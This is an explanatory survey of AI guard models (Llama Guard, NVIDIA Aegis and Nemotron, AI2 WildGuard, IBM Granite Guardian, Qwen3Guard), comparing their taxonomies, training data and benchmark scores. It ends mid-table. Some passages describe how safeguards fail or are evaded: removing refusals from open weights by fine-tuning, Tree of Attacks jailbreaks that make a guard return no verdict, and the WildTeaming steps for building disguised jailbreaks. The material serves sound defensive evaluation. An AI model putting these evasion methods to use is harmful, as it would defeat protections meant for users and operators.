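# Guard models beyond Llama Guard: NVIDIA Aegis, AI2 WildGuard, IBM Granite Guardian and Alibaba Qwen3Guard

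## Llama Guard and NVIDIA's Aegis models

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels what a user sends to a large language model, or what that model answers, as safe or harmful. The application acts on the label, usually by showing a stock refusal in place of the harmful text. Meta established this approach in December 2023 with Llama Guard. NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2, a non-profit laboratory), IBM and Alibaba have since released their own guard models.

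Most chat models are also trained to decline harmful requests, and this tendency is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. A guard is a separate program that protects only the applications whose operators install it, pay for it and keep it running. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) can leave the guard out. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), for instance, loads a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta and generates text without a guard. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals through further training.

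### How Llama Guard works

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, to classify text instead of chatting. Each request to the guard starts with a harm taxonomy, a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each one forbids and allows. The request then specifies whether to judge the user or the assistant, provides the conversation, and sets the format for the verdict. The guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by the codes of the violated categories. The original taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

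Prompt classification means judging the user's message, and response classification means judging the model's answer. A guard that checks only prompts would miss harmful answers to harmless questions. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

Because the taxonomy is in the prompt, a deployer can change it without retraining the model. To teach the guard to judge only by the list it was given, Meta deleted the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". The dataset was small, with 13,997 prompts and responses. The prompts came from a public Anthropic collection, a Llama model wrote the responses, and Meta's red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour) labelled them.

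Precision, recall, false positive rate and F1 are standard measures for comparing guards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a guard flags 120, of which 80 are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Even at this low rate, a third of the flags are wrong, because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), here 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

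All of these measures depend on the threshold above which the guard calls an item harmful, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a guard scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so a guard that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Llama Guard produces a verdict and also a score, which is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as its first word. Inan and colleagues report a different measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which tracks how much precision a guard loses as it catches more of the harm.

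Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each did best on the test data that matched its developer's own rules, a problem found throughout this field. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's service. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service was slightly ahead, 0.856 to 0.847.

The latest version is Llama Guard 4, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It came out on April 29, 2025, has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and covers 14 categories, including defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's technical description, gives results on an in-house test of response classification that Meta built around its own policy. In English, the guard caught 69% of harmful responses (recall), with a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61, 8 points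 higher than Llama Guard 3. Across seven other languages, it caught only 43%.

A deployer can run Llama Guard on prompts, responses or both. In Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts cut safety violations more than filtering responses did, but it raised the refusal rate more. This is what one would expect, since a prompt filter blocks a bad request before the chatbot can handle it well.

### The Aegis data

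NVIDIA built its first guard models on Llama Guard. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, thought Meta's categories were too coarse because Llama Guard grouped violence with hate and did not separate sexual content involving minors from other sexual content. Their taxonomy has 13 main categories and 9 sparse ones. The main categories add harassment, profanity, threats and privacy to the harms Meta covered. The sparse ones, such as fraud, malware and copyright, came from an "Other" box where annotators could type harms missing from the list.

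The team took prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness collection and had Mistral, an open-weight model, write the responses. Twelve annotators labelled 26,541 examples, with at least three annotations for each, and agreed about 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness, but much of it must have been over what counts as harmful. A guard trained on these labels therefore can't be expected to match a single correct answer much more closely than the annotators matched each other. The labels also apply to a whole exchange, so if a user made a harmful request and the model declined, the data do not record separately that the prompt was harmful and the response was fine.

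Some categories have few annotations. There are 2,979 for criminal planning but 190 for suicide and self-harm, 91 for threats and 66 for sexual content involving minors.

Aegis's annotators could use a label called "Needs Caution" when they were unsure or had too little context to tell. It accounts for 3,461 annotations, around 13% of the total. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to avoid forcing these cases into "unsafe", which would make a guard block people for ambiguous remarks. Instead, whoever deploys the guard decides how to handle them. A children's tutoring service might block the doubtful cases, for example, while a tool for novelists might let them through. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard later added a comparable middle label, "controversial".

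### Defensive and Permissive

NVIDIA turned that choice into two models. Both are Llama Guard fine-tuned further on 11,000 of the new examples with low-rank adaptation, which needs less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The team mapped "Needs Caution" to unsafe for the Defensive model and to safe for the Permissive model. The models differ only in this mapping, so comparing them shows how much the treatment of doubtful cases matters.

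It matters a good deal. Ghosh and colleagues tested both against the original Llama Guard on three sets: OpenAI Moderation, with 1,680 prompts; ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations between people and chatbots; and 1,199 examples held back from NVIDIA's own data. These are the F1 scores:

| Test set | Llama Guard | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 76 | 68 | 77 |
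| ToxicChat | 58 | 64 | 68 |
| NVIDIA's own test set | 62 | 85 | 76 |

On OpenAI's data, the Defensive model did worse than the Llama Guard model it was built on. Ghosh and colleagues note that this set contains many borderline items, and a guard trained to treat borderline items as harmful will flag many that OpenAI's annotators did not label harmful. Both versions improved on Llama Guard on ToxicChat. That gain is more persuasive because neither NVIDIA nor Meta had trained on ToxicChat data.

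The 23-point lead on NVIDIA's own test set deserves much less weight. The test examples come from the same prompts, annotators and taxonomy as the training examples. Llama Guard ran with Meta's six categories in its prompt. If an NVIDIA annotator marked a message harmful for profanity or for giving out someone's phone number, Llama Guard had no category for it, and its "safe" label counted as a miss.

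On NVIDIA's set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.930 and both new models had 0.941, so Llama Guard ranked harmful examples above harmless ones nearly as well as they did. This also suggests that most of the gap in F1 comes from the models' different thresholds for labeling an example harmful. A deployer could have closed some of the gap by lowering Llama Guard's threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran the guards on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous prompts. Llama Guard caught 87%, the Permissive model 98% and the Defensive model 100%. But because every prompt is harmful, the test measures only recall, and a guard that labeled everything unsafe would also score 100%.

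A smaller test looked at jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. One method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses a second language model to write and refine the attack. On 30 such prompts, the attack succeeded against Llama Guard 67% of the time and against the fine-tuned version 33% of the time. In many of the successful attacks, the guard failed to separate its instructions from the text it was meant to judge, and produced repeated words, gibberish or nothing instead of a verdict. An application therefore needs a rule for what to do when the guard returns no usable verdict, because treating a blank as "safe" would let the attack through.

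AI2 later ran both Aegis models in its own tests of its guard, WildGuard.

### Choosing among guards while they run

If the best guard depends on the data, a deployer who cannot predict the data cannot know in advance which guard to use. The second half of the Aegis paper proposes a way to choose among several guards as messages arrive, using a standard algorithm from learning theory known as exponential weights or Hedge.

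1. Give each of the K guards a weight of 1.
2. When a message arrives, get a verdict from every guard.
3. Pick one guard at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and act on its verdict.
4. Get feedback on the right answer from a human reviewer or some other judge.
5. Multiply each guard's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss measures how far that guard's verdict was from the feedback and η (eta) is the learning rate. This applies to every guard, whether or not step 3 picked it.
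6. Repeat with the next message.

A guard keeps its weight when it is right and loses a little when it is wrong. For example, if two guards both start with a weight of 1, each has a 50% chance of being picked first. If one guard errs in each of 20 rounds, with a loss of 1 each time and η = 0.05 as in the paper, its weight falls to exp(−0.05 × 20) = exp(−1), or about 0.37. If the other guard never errs, its weight stays at 1 and its chance of being picked rises to 1/1.37, or about 73%.

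That is slow when one guard is so much better than the other. Over those 20 rounds, the system would act on a wrong verdict nearly 8 times on average. After 100 rounds, the good guard has more than 99% of the probability, and the expected total number of mistakes levels off at around 14. Ghosh and colleagues also allow a learning rate that starts high and falls over time, √(8 log K / t) at round t, which would have moved almost all the probability to the good guard within the same 20 rounds.

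The method's main appeal is that it bounds regret, which is the expected loss of the whole procedure minus the loss of the single guard that proves best in hindsight. With a suitable learning rate, regret over T rounds with K guards grows no faster than the order of √(T log K). Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the procedure does about as well per message as if the deployer had known the best guard from the start. The bound holds for any sequence of messages, including an adversarial one.

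The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, though. It compares the procedure with the best guard in the pool, and if every guard misses the same jailbreak, the regret is zero and the jailbreak still gets through. Two of the three Aegis guards are near-twins descended from Llama Guard, so shared blind spots are likely. (The third came from a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model.)

The method also needs somebody to supply the right answers, and if a judge could review every message, there would be little need for guards. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using a company's compliance staff, who can review some of the traffic but not all of it. They propose alternating between a short adaptation phase, in which all the guards run and receive feedback on each message, and a much longer phase in which the currently favoured guard works alone. In their experiment, the system received prompts from the OpenAI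 Moderation set one at a time, and GPT-4 supplied the feedback instead of compliance staff. The procedure therefore finds the guard that agrees most often with GPT-4, which had caught 89% of the dangerous prompts on SimpleSafetyTests, fewer than any of the three guards it was judging. The experiment shows that the weights settle as the theory predicts, but whether this makes moderation safer depends on the judge.

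### NeMo Guardrails

A guard only produces a label, so other software has to send it the text and act on the result. NVIDIA's tool for this is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that predates both Llama Guard and Aegis. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *NeMo Guardrails* as a proxy between the user and the language model. It runs an input check on each message before the model receives it and an output check on the answer before the user sees it. Developers use a small language called Colang to write the rules and to set what happens when a check fails, such as replacing the answer with a fixed message.

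The first version used a prompt to ask a general-purpose model, rather than a specialised guard, whether the message or the answer was acceptable. With OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and both checks on, the system blocked close to 99% of a sample of harmful prompts and 2% of helpful ones. Without the checks, the model's trained-in refusals stopped 93% of the harmful prompts. Those prompts had the highest harm scores in an Anthropic collection, so they were probably the easy cases. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety and recommend it as an addition to a model's own training.

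They also planned to supplement the prompted checks with purpose-built models, and this has since happened. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, a developer now adds a ready-made check to the input, output or retrieval section of a configuration file, and can choose among NVIDIA's classifiers, open community models, prompted checks of the original kind and services run by other companies. NVIDIA also supports Llama Guard there. This makes a guard easy to add, replace or remove.

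### From Aegis to Nemotron

NVIDIA followed the original dataset with a second version, Aegis 2.0, and later moved its guards to the Nemotron brand. Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 is multilingual, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit say that support for it includes detecting the user's language so that the refusal is in the same language. NVIDIA built Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B to enforce a policy that the customer writes. The model can reason in text before giving its verdict or skip that step for speed. In March 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Content Safety, which accepts an image along with the text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* states that its base is Google's small Gemma 3 model, so by this point the line no longer used Llama Guard's weights.

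NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, released on June 2, 2026, merges the two. It has 4 billion parameters, handles 12 languages and one image per request, and uses the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy unless the customer supplies a policy. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks which supplements might lower cholesterol. This is unsafe under the default rules but safe under a customer policy that permits general health advice. Custom policies go further than Defensive and Permissive, which offered two fixed settings for doubtful cases.

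In NVIDIA's own tests, the model reached an F1 of 86 on prompts and 85 on responses from Aegis 2.0. On AI2's WildGuard test set, it scored 85 on prompts but 77 on responses. On prompts that combine text with images, its accuracy was 89% on the VLGuard benchmark but only 55% on MM-SafetyBench. NVIDIA estimated false alarms by running the model on three sets of ordinary questions about pictures, diagrams and documents, assuming every item was harmless. The model flagged between 0.1% and 6% of them.

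Reasoning before the verdict had mixed results. On a set of custom policies for different businesses, it raised the score for a game developer from 72 to 83 but lowered the score for a film producer from 86 to 73. On a separate test of general safety rules, it lowered the score by 5 points. Deployers would do well to try both settings on their own policy before paying for the extra text.

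## AI2's WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian

Llama Guard and the Aegis models judge whether a message or an answer is harmful. AI2's WildGuard, released in June 2024, also detects whether the chatbot refused. Besides judging harm, IBM's Granite Guardian, released that October, checks whether an answer matches the documents it is supposed to be based on.

### Why refusal needs its own label

WildGuard reads a user's prompt and a model's response and gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for the third label with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. One model might explain how, and another might decline because it can't give instructions for violence. Both responses are harmless,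 so a guard that detects only harm labels both "safe". It can't help a developer measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it looks harmful.

One workaround is to count every "safe" response as a refusal and every harmful one as compliance. Rao and colleagues tried this on responses to XSTest, a public set of prompts that includes many harmless questions containing alarming words. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, the F1 for detecting refusals was 64. Searching for typical refusal phrases scored 71, WildGuard 93 and GPT-4 98. Because WildGuard detects refusals well, it is useful for testing chat models as well as for filtering them. Alibaba later used it to grade the safety training of its Qwen models.

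WildGuard doesn't name the type of harm it detects, which Rao and colleagues list as a limitation. An operator who wants to send messages about self-harm to a helpline but block requests for malware would need another tool to tell them apart.

### WildGuard's data

WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. Language models wrote about 87% of the items. Most of the rest came from older safety datasets, and only 1,888 prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

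The harmful prompts cover 13 categories under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts for contrast. Some of these look dangerous because of a double meaning or a figure of speech, and others discuss a sensitive topic in an acceptable way.

To produce jailbreaks, the team used a method called WildTeaming:

1. Search logs of real conversations for potentially harmful requests.
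2. Have GPT-4 separate what each user wanted from the tactics the user tried, such as a fictional setting.
3. Pick between two and seven of these tactics at random and rewrite a plain prompt with them.

The team did this to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, a guard could learn that any elaborate role-play is an attack.

To collect responses, the team gave several models prompts with an added instruction to comply or refuse. GPT-4 then checked the labels. People who reviewed 500 items agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the prompt labels, 95% of the refusal labels and 82% of the labels for harmful responses. WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

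The test set began as 1,725 synthetic prompts with responses, and three people labelled each pair. Their agreement was 0.72 for refusals but only 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with the Aegis labels, this disagreement limits how well any guard can score.

### How WildGuard scored

These are F1 scores on AI2's test set:

| Guard | Plain prompts | Jailbreak-style prompts | Responses | Refusals |
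|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 66.5 | 53.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 82.0 | 74.5 | 49.1 | 41.8 |
| Aegis Permissive | 77.9 | 62.9 | 56.4 | 46.9 |

The largest gap between WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 is on jailbreak-style prompts. Llama Guard 2 handled plain requests reasonably well, but its score fell by almost half when the same kinds of request were disguised. WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 2 is smaller on responses, where another open guard, MD-Judge, outscored WildGuard with 76.8.

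WildGuard had an advantage on this test because its training data came from the same process as the test data. When Rao and colleagues removed the synthetic jailbreak-style prompts from the training data, the score on such prompts dropped from 85.5 to 77.1. That is still far above Llama Guard 2, so this similarity explains only part of the gap. Removing the real conversations lowered the score on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, though they were only a small part of the training data.

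On five public sets of prompts, WildGuard averaged 86.1, compared with 84.6 for GPT-4, 80.0 for each Aegis model and 77.0 for Llama Guard 2. It scored lower than Llama Guard 2 on OpenAI's moderation data, 72.1 to 76.1. It scored higher than both Aegis models on NVIDIA's own test set, but WildGuard's training data included prompts from the collection NVIDIA had used.

### A filter against safety training

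Rao and colleagues also compared adding a guard with training the model itself to refuse. They took Tulu-2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that complied with most jailbreaks, and a version of it with additional safety training. They ran each model alone and then with a guard that checked prompts and responses and replaced the answer with a refusal when it detected harm. The test used 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of a jailbreak, and GPT-4 judged whether the system had complied.

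In this table, "complied" is the share of harmful prompts that got through, and "refused" is the share of harmless prompts the system declined.

| Guard | Plain Tulu-2: complied | Plain Tulu-2: refused | Safety-trained: complied | Safety-trained: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
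| Aegis Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| Aegis Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

WildGuard alone did about as well as safety training alone (2.4% against 2.3%). Their refusal rates on 250 harmless prompts, 0.4% and 1.2%, differ by two prompts, which is too few to show that either is better. Results varied far more between guards. With Llama Guard 2, plain Tulu-2 still complied with more than half of the attacks. The Defensive Aegis model stopped most attacks but also blocked about one in six harmless prompts.

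Combining WildGuard with safety training was the safest option, but the guard helped less than its results on plain Tulu-2 would suggest. There, it missed about 3% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked (2.4 out of 79.8). If it had missed the same share of the jailbreaks that beat the safety-trained model, 0.07% of all attacks would have succeeded. The actual figure was ten times as high, at 0.7%, so the prompts that got past the training were often the same ones that got past the guard. Perhaps both had learned from similar examples and had similar weaknesses, or perhaps some of these prompts were borderline cases.

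Both were probably unusually well prepared. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset built with WildTeaming, the same method that produced WildGuard's training jailbreaks. The safety-trained Tulu-2 had been trained on WildJailbreak's training portion. The other guards had no such preparation. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so nobody revised an attack after WildGuard blocked it. The 2.4% therefore applies to familiar kinds of jailbreak, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

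WildGuard also requires extra computing power. It is about as large as the 7-billion-parameter model it was protecting, so the operator of a small chatbot has to run a second model of the same size. This matters less for a much larger chatbot. Rao and colleagues recommend the filter when further training isn't feasible, and in addition to training when it is.

### Granite Guardian as a risk detector

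IBM (2024) released the first Granite Guardian models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, on October 21, 2024, for developers to check prompts and responses in their applications. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), a paper released that December, describes how the models work and presents them as a risk detector that businesses can use with any language model, including another developer's chatbot. A business may worry as much about giving a customer a wrong answer as about giving an offensive one.

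IBM also trains its Granite chat models to follow a safety policy, according to its *Granite trust, safety and security*. It does not offer Granite Guardian as a replacement for training models to refuse unsafe requests.

Granite Guardian receives one risk definition at a time, whereas Llama Guard receives a whole list of categories at once. Its prompt template gives the model the role of a safety agent, presents the text to judge and defines a single risk. The model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text is harmful under that definition. A deployer can use a general definition of harm, use a narrower one for social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence or jailbreaking, or write a new one. Getting separate answers for several risks requires running the model several times, which takes more compute.

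The general definition is broad. Padhi and colleagues give "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt, although someone locked out of their own phone might well ask it.

Much of Granite Guardian's training data follows WildGuard's approach. IBM adapted AI2's instruction for writing harmless prompts that look harmful, used the same four headings for harm, and told models to comply or refuse to get varied responses. But IBM used the open-weight Mixtral models where AI2 had relied heavily on GPT-4. IBM also paid people to label 7,000 prompts and responses, then had people label another 1,000 that an early version of the guard had classified with the least confidence.

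### The risk score

Granite Guardian also returns a number. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and it may divide its "Yes" among several spellings. IBM looks at the 20 most probable first tokens and adds up the variants of each answer:

risk score = P(all "Yes" variants) / [P(all "Yes" variants) + P(all "No" variants)]

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.30, with the other 0.10 on unrelated tokens. The score is (0.50 + 0.10) / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.30), or about 0.67. If the calculation left out the lower-case "yes", the score would be about 0.63.

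The guard flags this message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A company that sends flagged messages to a human reviewer might choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while one that blocks them automatically might choose a high one. In IBM's tests, the 8B model caught 68% of harmful items at a threshold where it also flagged about 10% of harmless ones.

### Checks on retrieved documents

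Many business chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and has the model answer from them. Granite Guardian defines three ways this can go wrong.

- **Context relevance:** the retrieved passage doesn't help with the question. For example, the user asks about the history of treaty making and the passage explains what American states call their agreements.
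- **Groundedness:** the answer contains a claim that the passage doesn't support. In IBM's example, the passage gives July 16, 1964 as the first showing of an Andy Warhol film, but the answer gives December 24, 1922, which is the birthday of the man who screened it.
- **Answer relevance:** the answer doesn't address the question. A user asks in what month the AFL season originally began, and the model replies with the month in which it begins now.

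A grounded answer can still be false because the check compares it only with the passage. If the company's document is out of date, an answer that repeats the error will pass.

Padhi and colleagues tested groundedness on nine public datasets of summaries, dialogues and paraphrases. The 8B model had an average AUC of 0.854, second to the specialised checker Bespoke-MiniCheck at 0.873. That is a good result for a guard that also does other jobs. They did not report scores for the other two checks because there are few standard tests for them.

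### IBM's comparison with Llama Guard

For harmful content, the team pooled public test sets with about 11,300 items and ran each guard on them.

| Guard | AUC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 75.8 | 78.1% | 73.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 67.4 | 61.4% | 74.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 72.3 | 85.2% | 62.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 71.0 | 85.7% | 60.7% |
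| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 43.8 | 84.9% | 29.5% |

Granite Guardian 8B had the best AUC and F1. It caught more harmful content than Llama Guard 3, but its precision was lower (0.781 against 0.857). Given the share of harmful items in the test sets, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 14% of the harmless items, about twice as many as Llama Guard 3. In a service where nearly all messages are harmless, that false-positive rate could be a serious drawback at the default threshold.

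Llama Guard models scored higher than Granite Guardian on several individual datasets. Llama Guard 3 had a higher F1 on OpenAI's moderation data (79.2 to 74.5). Llama Guard 2 scored higher on all three sets of XSTest responses, including the one for harmful responses (90.8 to 84.9). On ToxicChat, Granite Guardian had the best F1, but the original Llama Guard had a higher AUC (0.955 to 0.940).

Granite Guardian led on both measures on NVIDIA's Aegis data, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. All three sets draw on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness collection, which was also the main source for IBM's human-labelled training data. Padhi and colleagues say they favoured tests unlike the training data, but these three sets are fairly similar to it and make up nearly half of the pooled items.

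In another set, AI2's XSTest responses for refusal detection, IBM counted every refusal as safe and every compliance as harmful. A helpful answer to a harmless question therefore counts as harmful, which is the confusion WildGuard's third label was meant to clear up. Every guard scored below 43 on this set, but it makes up only about 4% of the total, so it has little effect on the overall ranking.

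IBM's comparison with Google's ShieldGemma means little. IBM ran ShieldGemma with only one of its policies, "Dangerous Content", even on test sets that include hate speech and sexual content, which probably accounts for much of ShieldGemma's low recall.

IBM did not run WildGuard or Aegis at all. But AI2 and IBM both tested Llama Guard 2, and on five sets their scores for it match to within half a point, so their results for their own guards on those sets should be roughly comparable too. These are the F1 scores that Rao and colleagues and Padhi and colleagues reported:

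| Test set | Llama Guard 2 (AI2 / IBM) | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3.0 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 47.1 / 47.2 | 70.8 | 64.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 76.1 / 75.8 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Aegis prompts | 71.8 / 71.8 | 89.4 | 87.4 |
| BeaverTails | 71.8 / 71.8 | 84.4 | 77.6 |
| XSTest harmful responses | 90.8 / 90.8 | 94.7 | 84.9 |

WildGuard is ahead on four of the five. Had IBM included it, Granite Guardian's lead would have looked less secure.

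### Later versions

IBM improved Granite Guardian over several releases. It also made a smaller version, with 5 billion parameters, by removing redundant layers from an 8B model. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports a 1.4x speedup with no loss of accuracy. The smaller model ranked third on GuardBench, an outside test.

Version 4.1 came out in April 2026. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* calls it a direct replacement for version 3.3, though the model card, IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, gives it a slightly lower F1 on harm, 0.79 against 0.81. The new version scored higher on OpenAI's moderation data (0.83 against 0.77) and lower on BeaverTails (0.79 against 0.84). One possible reason is its definition of harm, which now covers only text that is harmful "across all contexts and audiences". This should make it flag fewer borderline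 items, which can raise or lower its score depending on the test set.

The big improvement is in judging criteria that the customer writes, which need not concern safety. A customer can ask, for example, whether a response has no more than three sentences. On a test with several such requirements per prompt, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) rose from 0.458 for version 3.3, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.844. The ordinary Granite 4.1 chat model scored 0.569 when prompted to do the same task, so most of the gain came from training the guard for it.

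Version 4.1 is also better at spotting faulty function calls, in which a model acting as an agent passes a tool the wrong argument or calls a tool that doesn't exist. Balanced accuracy on this task rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The guard can write out its reasoning before the verdict, but this did not improve its scores on harm (0.78) or the custom requirements (0.827), and IBM warns that the written reasoning may not be faithful.

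IBM's product page offers the guard in version 4.1, although IBM has since released a newer generation of chat models, described in *Granite 4.2 Language Models*. IBM trained and tested version 4.1 of the guard only in English. IBM recommends the main guard models for monitoring, evaluation and spot checks, where a moderate delay is acceptable. For applications with tighter limits on cost or delay, IBM suggests a much smaller model with 38 million parameters, which detects only hate, abuse and profanity.

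## Alibaba's Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen team saw two faults in earlier guards. Most of them classified text only as "safe" or "unsafe", and a single boundary between the two can't suit every customer. They also checked an answer only once it was complete, but most chatbots display an answer as they generate it, so the user may read the harmful part before the guard flags it.

Qwen (2025) introduced Qwen3Guard on September 23, 2025 as the first guard model in the Qwen family. It comes in two versions, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or answer and writes a verdict, much as Llama Guard does. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores an answer token by token while the chatbot is still writing. Qwen recommends Gen for labelling and filtering datasets and for training other models, and Stream for live services. Alibaba Cloud also sells a guardrail service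 that runs on Qwen3Guard.

Qwen3Guard-Gen labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", then lists the harm categories it found. When it checks a chatbot's answer, it also labels whether the chatbot refused, as WildGuard does. On AI2's test set, the 4B model detected refusals with an F1 of 90.2, compared with 88.6 for WildGuard.

### How the team made the controversial label

The training set has 1.19 million prompts and responses, about 14 times as many as WildGuard's. To stop the guard from reacting to particular words or phrasings, the team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Chat models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team got many of those from base models, which lack that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their votes matched a set of human labels with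 an F1 above 90.

Few of these items carried the label "controversial", so the team created more from disagreements between models:

1. Split the data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two guards on half A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one guard becomes strict and the other loose.
3. Label half B with both guards. Where they disagree, mark the item "controversial".
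4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The team contradicts itself about step 2. It reports that doubling the share of safe examples made a guard more permissive, but then says that the strict guard had the extra safe examples. The first statement is more plausible, because a classifier trained mostly on safe examples tends to label more inputs safe. The team probably swapped the two descriptions by mistake, but anyone repeating the method would need to check which mix gives which result.

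"Controversial" therefore means that a modest change in the training mix would change the verdict. People will disagree about some of these items, and others may just be hard for a model to classify. NVIDIA's similar "Needs Caution" label came from human annotators.

A deployer can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). To test whether the extra label helps, the team also trained a 4B guard without it. These are F1 scores on prompts, from before a final round of label cleaning that added about a point or less on average:

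| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard's test set | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

The ordinary two-label guard scored between the two modes on all four sets. Compared with that guard, a deployer would gain up to 10 points by choosing the right mode and lose up to 11 by choosing the wrong one.

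### Benchmarks with different policies

The table also shows that the benchmarks apply different standards of harm. Aegis's annotators marked many borderline prompts unsafe, while the labels in ToxicChat and OpenAI's set are more permissive, so no single threshold suits all of them. WildGuard, for example, fits the Aegis labels well but flags too much of OpenAI's data.

Most of the disagreement concerns prompts. Switching the 8B model between modes changes its F1 by 12 to 15 points on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis. On responses, it changes the score by less than 2 points on six of seven test sets and by 6 points on SafeRLHF.

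The Qwen team suspects that some of the benchmarks' creators would block a risky prompt before it reaches the chatbot, while others would let it through and check the answer, expecting the chatbot to handle most such prompts well. If someone asks how a particular poison works, blocking the question is safer when the chatbot is unreliable, but it also turns away students and worried parents. Letting it through serves them, as long as the chatbot or a response check stops any answer that would help a poisoner. Annotators probably agree more easily on responses because they can see what the chatbot gave away and don't have to guess what the user wanted or what the chatbot would do.

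### What the headline scores leave out

The team compared Qwen3Guard with other guards on seven English test sets for prompts and seven for responses. Its published averages for Qwen3Guard use the score from whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each set. The strict and loose rows below each average the team's scores for that mode alone.

| Guard | Prompts, average F1 | Responses, average F1 |
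|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, better mode on each set | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose mode | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
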